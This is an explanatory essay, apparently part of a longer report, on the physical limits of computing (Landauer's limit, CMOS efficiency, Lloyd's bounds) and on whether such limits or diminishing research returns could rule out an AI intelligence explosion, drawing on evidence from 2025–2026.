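A colder computer needs less energy per erasure, but a refrigerator has to pump the heat out to warmer surroundings. At 3 kelvins each erasure takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvins. Even the best possible refrigerator, however, would release 100 times as much heat as it removes, so the total energy used is the same. Only a computer with cold surroundings, such as one in deep space, would save energy.

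Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information. A Toffoli gate avoids this by taking three bits and flipping the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores all three bits.

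In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps like this one. It keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer, then runs backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. In principle, such a computer has no minimum heat per step. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), reversible computing is the only way around Landauer's limit.

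Reversible computing is difficult in practice. Running a computation backwards takes extra time and memory, and a computer that corrects its errors has to erase them, so Lloyd expects any real computer to give off some heat. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes superconducting circuits that ran at 4 kelvins on less energy than Landauer's threshold but apparently didn't work at large sizes.

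### How far chips are from Landauer's limit

At 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit, one joule can erase about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits. Comparing this with a chip requires an estimate of how many bits a calculation erases. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume about 10 for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, which loses 8 bits, and they add a couple for intermediate steps. The limit is then 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per joule. They estimate that current chips perform about 10<sup>13</sup> per joule, which leaves room for a 3.5-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

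Ten erasures is optimistic for an ordinary circuit. A simple circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains 64 AND gates and dozens of adders, and most of these lose information. To erase only ten bits, the circuit would have to do nearly all of its intermediate work reversibly. The table shows how much this assumption matters.

| Bits erased per calculation | Limit (calculations per joule) | Room above 10<sup>13</sup> |
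|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 3.5 million-fold |
| 100 | 3.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 350,000-fold |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 35,000-fold |

Using a newer chip hardly changes the answer. At its top advertised speed, NVIDIA's Rubin can do about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second with 4-bit numbers. If it draws around 2,000 watts, it does about 2.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per joule. If a 4-bit calculation erases five bits, Rubin is still almost three million times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows.

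*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* predicted in 2016 that efficiency would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years. For the low end, it assumed that every transistor in a processor discards a bit in every cycle, which would have left room for only a thousandfold improvement. It also assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 1.57 years, as it had since 1946, but the doubling time since 2000 has been about 2.7 years. At that pace, a 3.5-million-fold improvement would take 59 years and a 35,000-fold improvement 41 years.

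### What ordinary transistors could reach

Nearly all computer chips use a kind of transistor circuit called CMOS, which throws away almost all of the energy in each switch as heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how efficient such chips could become. They split the energy of one calculation into two parts, one for transistors and one for wires:

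$$E = N Q + N C L V^2$$

$N$ is the number of transistors that switch during the calculation, and $Q$ is the energy each one uses. Each switch also charges a wire of average length $L$ to a voltage $V$, and $C$ is the wire's capacitance per metre, which is the charge each metre stores per volt.

A transistor must use much more energy than Landauer's minimum because heat makes particles jiggle at random. If an energy barrier $B$ separates the two states of a switch, the chance that the jiggling flips it is roughly $e^{-B/k_BT}$. With a barrier equal to Landauer's minimum, the chance is one half, so the switch would be useless. With a barrier 90 times higher, the chance is about 8 × 10<sup>−28</sup>, and a chip that made 10<sup>20</sup> switches a second would make an error about once every five months. Ho and colleagues allow for between 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> and 10<sup>−18</sup> joules per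 switch.

Assuming that a 4-bit calculation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches, and taking the middle of the range for this and every other quantity, the wires use about as much energy as the transistors. Wires are harder to improve than transistors, because making a wire thinner hardly changes its capacitance per metre, which stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022.

Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values from these ranges. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit calculations per joule, about 200 times as efficient as NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could easily be as little as 40-fold or as much as 1,000-fold. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach the central estimate by the mid-2040s.

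Rubin is also about 190 times below the central estimate, on the same assumption about its power. The matching figures don't show that chips have stopped improving since 2023, because Ho and colleagues counted each of the H100's 16-bit calculations as sixteen 4-bit ones, and real chips gain much less than that from lower precision.

The estimate probably understates the energy needed to fetch data from memory. A 16-bit calculation takes about 0.15 trillionths of a joule, but fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 trillionths. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Designers reduce this energy use by using each fetched number many times. Ho and colleagues base their wire lengths on the arithmetic circuits alone, so programs that constantly fetch new data would reach a limit sooner.

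Heat and distance also constrain chips. Transistors have shrunk faster than their power use has fallen. Markov notes that a chip would therefore overheat if all its transistors switched at once, so designers have to keep some idle. He also describes how the finite speed of signals limits parallel computing. In $t$ steps, a signal on a flat chip can reach a number of processors proportional to $t^2$. Each can do at most $t$ steps of work in that time, so the total work that can affect the answer grows as $t^3$. A calculation that takes one processor a trillion steps therefore needs at least around 10,000 steps on a flat chip, however many processors it has. In a three-dimensional computer, the total grows as $t^4$, and the minimum falls to around 1,000 steps.

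Markov argues that engineers often find ways around limits that look fundamental. Chipmakers print patterns on silicon with light. A standard optics formula implied that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres couldn't print details smaller than about 69 nanometres, but chipmakers used that light to make chips with 22-nanometre technology, partly by distorting the original pattern so that the blurred image came out in the right shape.

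The 200-fold estimate could fail in a similar way, since it excludes reversible circuits, optical connections, analogue computing and chips that calculate inside their memory. It may hold for CMOS but not for computing as a whole, just as the limit on clock speed didn't stop parallel chips from getting faster.

If CMOS remains the standard, its physical limit also limits how far the cost of computing can fall. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Even if chips became free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. If they also became 200 times more energy-efficient, it would be about 2,200 times cheaper, and after that the cost could fall only if electricity became cheaper.

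### What a kilogram of matter could do

In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a German-American mathematician, combined Einstein's $E = mc^2$ with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. He concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most $c^2/h$, or 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup>, bits a second, where $h$ is Planck's constant. Lloyd mentions that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's own bound uses a later theorem, which says that a system with average energy $E$ needs at least $h/4E$ seconds to change into a clearly different state. If every operation requires such a change, a computer can do at most

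$$\frac{4E}{h}$$

operations a second, whether it divides the energy among many slow parts or a few fast ones. A kilogram contains 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, so the bound is 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup>, four times Bremermann's. It depends on how much energy the computer contains, not on how much it turns into heat, so reversible computing doesn't avoid it.

To reach this speed, the computer would have to convert its entire mass into usable energy, which would turn it into a plasma at about a billion degrees. The plasma would also need almost perfect control. Lloyd calculates that even with one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, about the power output of the Sun. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit in each atomic nucleus, he estimates a maximum of about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second.

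Physicists still disagree about the exact bound. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers it by three orders of magnitude for parallel computing and nine for serial computing. Others have described ways to chain operations that would, in principle, need arbitrarily little energy per step. These disputes make no difference to current engineering. Even if each of Rubin's calculations counts as a thousand logical operations, Rubin is still 20 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter. Markov considers bounds like Lloyd's too loose to limit practical computers.

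### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and weighs less than 1.5 kilograms. The laws of physics therefore allow human-level intelligence at that size and power. Anyone who claims that physics will keep machines below human level would have to identify something that nerve cells can do and no artificial device ever could.

Davidson and colleagues assume that everything a person learns in a lifetime takes about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10<sup>15</sup> per second, or 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> per joule. By this estimate, the brain is only about five times as efficient as the chips they describe. A CMOS chip at the limit estimated by Ho and colleagues could do as many calculations per second as the brain on 0.2 watts. But nobody knows which events in a brain should count as calculations, so the figure could easily be wrong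 by a factor of 100 or more.

The brain doesn't show how far intelligence can go above the human level, and it would be surprising if evolution had stopped at the maximum. Brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and nerve signals travel at no more than around 100 metres a second, about a million times slower than signals in a wire. Davidson and colleagues add that people spend little of their lives on focused study and have to coordinate through language.

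In what they call a rough research note, researchers estimate that better software alone could make AI training about 13 orders of magnitude more efficient. Five of those orders come from assuming that training GPT-6, which didn't exist when they wrote, would take 10<sup>29</sup> calculations, compared with 10<sup>24</sup> for a person. They add another 4 to 12 for improving on the way people learn, which gives a range of 9 to 17, with 13 in the middle. That range is too wide to locate a ceiling.

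More computing also might not bring much more ability. Suppose a chess program examines every possible sequence of moves, with about 30 options at each move. Looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much computing, so a million times as much computing adds only about four moves. Better programs examine far fewer sequences, but in many other problems each further gain may multiply the computing needed by a similar amount. If so, machines could stay fairly close to human ability even though physics would allow vastly more calculations.

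### Why exponential growth must end

Sustained exponential growth would soon reach even a very distant limit. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, uses this to argue that the growth of technology and the economy must slow almost to zero "relatively soon". As in the earlier example of sunlight, the exact limit hardly matters, because a limit ten times higher adds only 3.3 doublings. Lloyd estimated in 2000 that computers were 40 orders of magnitude below his ultimate limit. That is 133 doublings, which would take about 270 years at one every two years. Lloyd rounds this to 250 and thinks it highly unlikely that the trend could last that long.

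Vinding cites a similar calculation for energy by the physicist Tom Murphy. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would increase tenfold every century. Within 400 years people would have to cover the whole Earth with solar panels, oceans included, and within 1,350 years they would need all of the Sun's output. Nuclear fusion on Earth wouldn't sustain this growth for long, because the power plants would eventually have to produce more power than the Sun.

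Vinding's argument about economic growth relies on the economist Robin Hanson. If world output doubles every 15 years, it grows by a factor of 10<sup>60</sup> in 3,000 years. There are about 10<sup>10</sup> people now and about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms in the galaxy, so by then every atom would have to support one person at today's standard of living.

One objection is that economic value may depend on how people arrange matter rather than on how much of it they have. The board game Go has more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms. Vinding replies that people pay for actual songs and films, not for possible ones, and that producing or sending anything takes energy. His reply seems right for growth by a factor of 10<sup>60</sup>, but it doesn't show how much value people could get from a given amount of energy.

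He also accepts that current physics might be wrong, but it has survived far more testing than the assumptions about oil fields or Internet users used to predict earlier ceilings. The conclusion that growth can't continue at a constant percentage forever is about as secure as a long-range forecast can be.

As Vinding says himself, the argument does not settle whether growth will fade gradually from now on or first become much faster. Hanson has suggested that the world economy might one day double about every two weeks. At a hundred times the current growth rate, the economy would reach the same limits in 30 years instead of 3,000.

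### Whether growth stops before a given level

Ruling out a particular level requires a limit below it. The table shows how long the world economy would take to reach various sizes if it kept doubling every 15 years.

| Size compared with today | Years needed | Does Hanson's atom count rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50 | No |
| 1,000 times | 150 | No |
| 1 million times | 300 | No |
| 10<sup>60</sup> times | 3,000 | Very probably |
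| 10<sup>200</sup> times | 10,000 | Yes, unless value can grow without matter |

A million-fold increase may still be impossible for another reason, such as a shortage of energy or researchers, but the fact that growth must end someday is not evidence that it is impossible.

Some technologies are close enough to a physical limit to rule out modest improvements. Vinding mentions that electric motors are often about 90% efficient, so nobody will ever build one that does twice as much work with the same electricity. Computing has much more room to improve. If errors in the estimate by Ho and colleagues follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 80% chance that CMOS chips can become at least 50 times as efficient as the H100, but less than a 1% chance that they can become 10,000 times as efficient. A 10,000-fold improvement would probably need another technology, but Landauer's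 limit wouldn't prevent it.

Total computing can also grow after chips reach their efficiency limit, because people can build more chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips could use about 100 times their present share of the world's electricity, and that solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would give AI chips 300,000 times as much energy. If CMOS chips also became 200 times as efficient, total computing could grow 60-million-fold without any new kind of transistor or any power from space.

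## Can a limit rule out an intelligence explosion?

A physical limit would stop machine intelligence from growing forever, but an intelligence explosion could happen long before machines reached that limit. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for such an explosion. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

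That doesn't follow from his premises alone, because each new machine might be only slightly better than the last. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, and each later gain is nine tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on). The machines would keep improving forever but never become more than about 2.7 times as intelligent as the first.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a premise that would fill this gap, the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of systems is therefore 10% more intelligent than the last, 73 generations multiply intelligence by a thousand. If each generation also works 10% faster than the one before, and the first takes a year, all 73 take less than 11 years.

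Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Chalmers supports the thesis with a single example. Chalmers considered the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer, while an average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that gains will stay proportionate over dozens of generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

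Whether a limit rules out an intelligence explosion depends partly on the definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines one as AI capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time, which any physical limit rules out. But most advocates expect something less extreme. Thorstad cites two who require a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. The research group Forethought describes a hypothesis that once AI systems can do all of AI research by themselves, they would quickly develop better systems, which would develop better ones still. Only a low enough limit would rule out either of these explosions.

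### The claim that growth is always S-shaped

Of the critics discussed here, only Modis claims that a singularity cannot happen. In his 2012 chapter, he argues that all natural growth follows S-curves, so anything that seems to be growing exponentially must eventually level off. He limits the claim to the 21st century, but adds that he would extend his reassurance about superhuman machines to 2700.

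Kurzweil accepts that exponential trends turn into S-curves, but expects this to happen only after the singularity. He and Modis therefore disagree about the height of the ceiling. Modis estimates the height by comparing a logistic curve with the exponential it initially follows. When the logistic curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the exponential is 15% higher than the logistic, and he thinks most people would then agree that the two have separated. He concludes that the increase remaining after Kurzweil's "knee" is between sevenfold and the 14-fold mentioned earlier.

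But a trend that is still exponential could be at 1% of its ceiling or at a billionth of it. Modis rejects such low figures because he thinks nothing can have a serious impact on society before it reaches about 10% of its final size. He compares it to a tree seedling, which a rabbit can easily eat. Yet the number of transistors on a processor has risen about 73-fold since he wrote in 2012, so it was then at most 1.4% of its eventual maximum. Computers had already changed society a great deal by that time.

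An S-curve can also describe an explosion. Modis contrasts natural growth with explosions, which he calls exponential, but the energy released by an atomic bomb also levels off, because the bomb blows itself apart, and the bomb can still destroy a city. Even if growth in machine intelligence must end, it need not be slow or small.

Modis also argues that society restrains runaway trends, often without anyone planning it. He thinks environmentalists slowed nuclear power after the 1970s because it was growing too fast. Something similar could happen to AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This is a good reason to think people might prevent an explosion, but it doesn't make one impossible. Opposition to nuclear power also took years to build, and an explosion might not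 last that long.

His last argument is that superhuman machines would have to study the human body to acquire its "physical intelligence", such as the ability to heal and reproduce. They would need bodies of their own to study it, and he thinks they couldn't build those without the knowledge they were looking for. But people already build robots and could do experiments for a machine. A machine also doesn't need to know how wounds heal to design a better AI system.

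### Does history point to a slowdown?

In the same book, the cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti made a weaker claim. They found none of the philosophical objections to human-like AI compelling, but doubted that machines would easily surpass people after matching them. They thought the recent history of neuroscience and AI suggested a trend in the opposite direction. The history they drew on ended in 2012, just as neural networks began to make rapid progress at recognising images, so it is weak evidence about AI today.

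Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an intelligence explosion is likely, wrote in a reply published with their chapter that steeply diminishing returns don't fit the history of intelligence. Evolution took more than 500 million years to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, an ape-like relative of early humans, but only about four million to get from there to modern humans. If each step had been much harder than the one before, the second period should have been longer. He thought technology had a similar history, with roughly constant inputs producing increasing outputs.

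The evolutionary argument is suggestive, but natural selection may not have favoured intelligence equally strongly throughout. A bigger brain uses more energy, and for most animals the benefits of extra intelligence may not have outweighed that drawback. Yudkowsky also looks only at the lineage that led to humans, and most other animals' brains show no comparable acceleration. His claim about technology is harder to defend, because American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, so the inputs were far from constant.

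His other objection is much better. A trend from a period when people improved machines may not continue once machines improve machines. He compares this to a nuclear reactor in which each neutron releases 1.0006 new neutrons on average. The number of neutrons then doubles about every 1,200 generations, and without control rods the reactor melts down. If each neutron released only 0.9994 new ones, the reaction would die out. The comparison shows how much a feedback loop can matter, but not whether AI research is above or below the threshold for runaway growth.

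Yudkowsky also said that nobody had produced a realistic model that fits this history and avoids an explosion once machines design machines. Economists have since built models that include this feedback loop, and in them growth can explode or fade, depending on quantities that researchers can try to measure.

### Why Thorstad doubts an explosion

Thorstad says his arguments don't show that an explosion is physically impossible. He thinks the claim that growth in intelligence will be sustained and accelerating is extraordinary, so its advocates need very strong evidence, and that they don't have it.

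One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation, but by the 2000s the figure was less than one. He adds that replacing human researchers with machines won't solve this, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain, not from who is looking for them. That is right, but the total number of discoveries can still rise if the number of researchers grows fast enough.

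He also expects bottlenecks, because a program's slowest parts limit its total speed, as they do on parallel chips. New chips require mines, factories and power stations, and he doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. These bottlenecks could prevent an explosion, but they might still leave room for a large one. For example, if AI research became ten times faster, companies would make a decade of progress in a year.

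Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and several other tasks.

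However, whether gains look linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Neither measure shows how much a better AI system speeds up AI research, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

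### When growth accelerates despite falling returns

To compare the opposing effects, it helps to add one number, $\lambda$, to the formula for falling research productivity:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

As before, $A$ is the level of technology, $S$ is research effort, and $\beta$ describes how quickly research gets harder. The new number, $\lambda$, describes how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 41% faster, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.

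Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that research effort rises in proportion to technology, so that $S = cA$ for some constant $c$. The formula becomes

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, the growth rate rises as technology improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if $\lambda$ is smaller, growth fades. Research productivity falls whenever $\beta$ is above zero and $\lambda$ is no more than 1, so productivity can fall throughout an explosion.

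Researchers can estimate which case applies without knowing $\lambda$ or $\beta$ separately. When technology grows at a steady rate, $\lambda/\beta$ equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio is about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the American economy.

The first example is chips, with $\lambda$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.2. If the number of transistors initially grew by 35% a year and research effort rose in proportion to it, the first doubling would take 1.5 years and the second about ten months. Each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before, so the formula would give an infinite number of transistors after 3.6 years, even though research productivity would fall by 13% with every doubling.

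For the whole economy, with $\lambda$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 3.4, growth slows under the same assumption, though less than it would with a constant number of researchers. Starting from growth of 1.5% a year, the first doubling of productivity would take about 120 years and the second about 630.

These examples are illustrations, not forecasts. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip has never doubled the amount of research on chips, because people did most of the thinking. But the examples show that falling research productivity rules out an explosion only if research gets harder faster than the extra effort can make up for.

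### Adding a ceiling

To see what a limit would change, suppose that technology in the chip example can never exceed 1,000 times its present level. A damping term like the one in the logistic equation gives

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = 0.35\,A^{0.8}\left(1 - \frac{A}{1000}\right)$$

with $A$ equal to 1 today. The table shows how many years it takes to reach various levels.

| Level compared with today | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 | Delay caused by the ceiling |
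|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.52 | 1.52 | Less than a day |
| 10 times | 3.01 | 3.01 | 3 days |
| 100 times | 3.48 | 3.50 | 8 days |
| 500 times | 3.55 | 3.59 | 15 days |
| 900 times | 3.56 | 3.62 | 24 days |
| 2,000 times | 3.56 | Never | |

The ceiling rules out the last row but hardly affects the others. At the start, it lowers growth from 35% a year to 34.97%. Growth keeps accelerating until technology has improved 444-fold, and then the ceiling begins to slow it down. At a steady 35% a year, a 900-fold improvement would take 19 years.

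Even a ceiling as low as 14 times today's level, the highest that Modis thought likely, wouldn't prevent a short burst of accelerating growth. With the same feedback, a tenfold improvement would take 3.9 years, compared with 6.6 years at a steady 35%. The burst might still be too small to count as an intelligence explosion.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion by dividing the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, a small improvement in AI leads to larger ones later, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. In the chip example, the ratio starts at about 5 and falls to 1 when technology has improved 444-fold. Research gets so hard near a ceiling that the feedback must eventually weaken, but progress can still accelerate before then. Burtsev adds that a scientific breakthrough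 might raise the ceiling.

His model limits the speed of an explosion in another way, because an improvement can't speed up research until a company has built it into a new AI system. If Burtsev's ratio is 2 and each new system takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however much the company spends. The chip example has no such delay, so the growth in its final months is unrealistically fast.

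### How strong is the feedback in 2026?

AI companies now use their own systems heavily in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that each engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code, rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. These figures show that researchers find AI useful, but not how much faster they make discoveries. Progress could have increased as much as the amount of code, but most of the extra code may be work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

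Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their calculation uses three numbers:

1. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ for AI algorithms is about 1. The computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year, while research effort has roughly tripled.
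2. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index, so tripling their efficiency adds about seven points.
3. Each extra point raises research effort by an unknown percentage.

For the feedback to sustain accelerating growth, each point has to raise research effort by about 15%, so seven points would roughly triple it. Efficiency and effort would then both triple, which is the borderline case when $\lambda$ equals $\beta$.

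Thorstad's point that exponential inputs bring linear gains therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. The index rises linearly as computing power grows exponentially, but growth would still accelerate if each extra point helped researchers enough.

To estimate the value of a point, Cunningham and colleagues compared two versions of Claude that are 16 points apart. The older one came out in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

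Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research also needs computing power for experiments. The table shows the effect if researchers account for only a third of research effort. For comparison, it also includes a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, under the assumption that these gains came from the same 16 points.

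| Reported gain in productivity | Gain per point if people are all of research effort | Gain per point if people are a third of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| 4 times | 9.1% | 2.9% |

Under the third column's assumption, reported gains of two to four times leave the feedback roughly five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. The futurist Ramez Naam estimates the same range in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He still expects extremely rapid progress and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

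### How far the estimates can be trusted

The threshold of 15% depends on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues mention an estimate that AI algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. All else equal, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by its coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than assumed, the threshold should be higher.

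An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive, and the last four raised this to 4 times. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be 28% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

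Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In a note published by METR (2026), they call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is some evidence that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself when they measured it, but poor evidence about what will happen in two years.

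Newer evidence supports both sides. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a METR report on Anthropic's internal data. METR found that progress had accelerated in late 2025, ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Naam, by contrast, sees no acceleration yet. The METR report relies on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on unpublished data, so outsiders can't easily check it.

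Even if METR's guess is right, it doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself. A new tool can make researchers faster once, and progress can then continue at the higher speed without accelerating further. Burtsev argues more generally that progress can be rapid when his ratio is below 1, and that when the ratio first passes 1, the acceleration may be too slow to notice.

According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue against an explosion because each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That is evidence that $\beta$ is above zero, but an explosion requires only that $\beta$ be smaller than $\lambda$. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that an explosion may be coming because AI quickly went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving famous mathematical problems, and AI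 research resembles mathematics. But a computer can often check a proof with little time or computing power, while testing a new way to train AI may take weeks and a great deal of computing power.

One direct test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version that people had already improved 78 times. AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest so far. This suggests that they couldn't yet replace the best human contestants, though such a highly optimised version was very hard to improve.

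### Short bursts and shortages of computing power

AI may first speed up the parts of research that are easiest to automate. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then slows once those apples are gone.

Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them 1,000 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Some components also have their own limits. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast.

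A spurt might also be confined to a few skills. AI systems could become extremely good at improving algorithms, whose results are easy to measure, without becoming much better at running a company or treating patients. Scores on some tests would then keep rising rapidly while most of the economy changed slowly. A forecaster who used those tests as a proxy for general intelligence would wrongly conclude that an intelligence explosion had happened.

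However, other feedback could make up for a weak loop. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data. Improvements also spread between companies. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to further improvements worth 0.6 times as much at that company and 0.6 times as much at its rival. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because each improvement leads to further improvements worth 1.2 times as much in total.

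A shortage of computing power is the most plausible limit on how fast an explosion could go. Better algorithms may help much more when companies have more computing power to use them with. In an extreme version of this idea, which Cunningham and colleagues describe in an appendix, AI capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used for training. If $T$ stays at 10, capability stops at 100, even if AI researchers improve the algorithms a millionfold. Capability could then grow no faster than the square of computing power, so companies would have to build more chips and power stations to go further.

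If AI research works like this, a forecaster could rule out an explosion before a given date by showing that nobody can build enough chips in time. That limit would move as factories expanded. But the formula is deliberately extreme, and nobody knows how closely real AI research resembles it. A company could test this by holding the computing power used for training fixed and measuring how far capability rises from better algorithms alone.

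## What AI trends of 2025 and 2026 show about limits

In late 2026 the main measures of AI progress were still rising about as fast as they had since 2024, though a shortage of computing power may eventually slow progress. Some test scores had levelled off because AI systems were answering nearly every question correctly. The clearest limits are on what companies put into AI, especially money. Their spending can't keep growing at its present rate for another ten years.

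### When a test runs out of questions

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics problems. When the test launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Epoch then declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best systems. As with the child's spelling test, the graph of scores will now stay flat however much the systems improve.

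The first and last scores also come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a system that solves it correctly gets no credit, so scores on the old set might have levelled off well below 100%.

All scores in the table are on the corrected set. The first two come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The last column is the share of problems solved divided by the share missed.

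| System | Release | Score | Odds of solving a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | 7 to 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | 41 to 1 |

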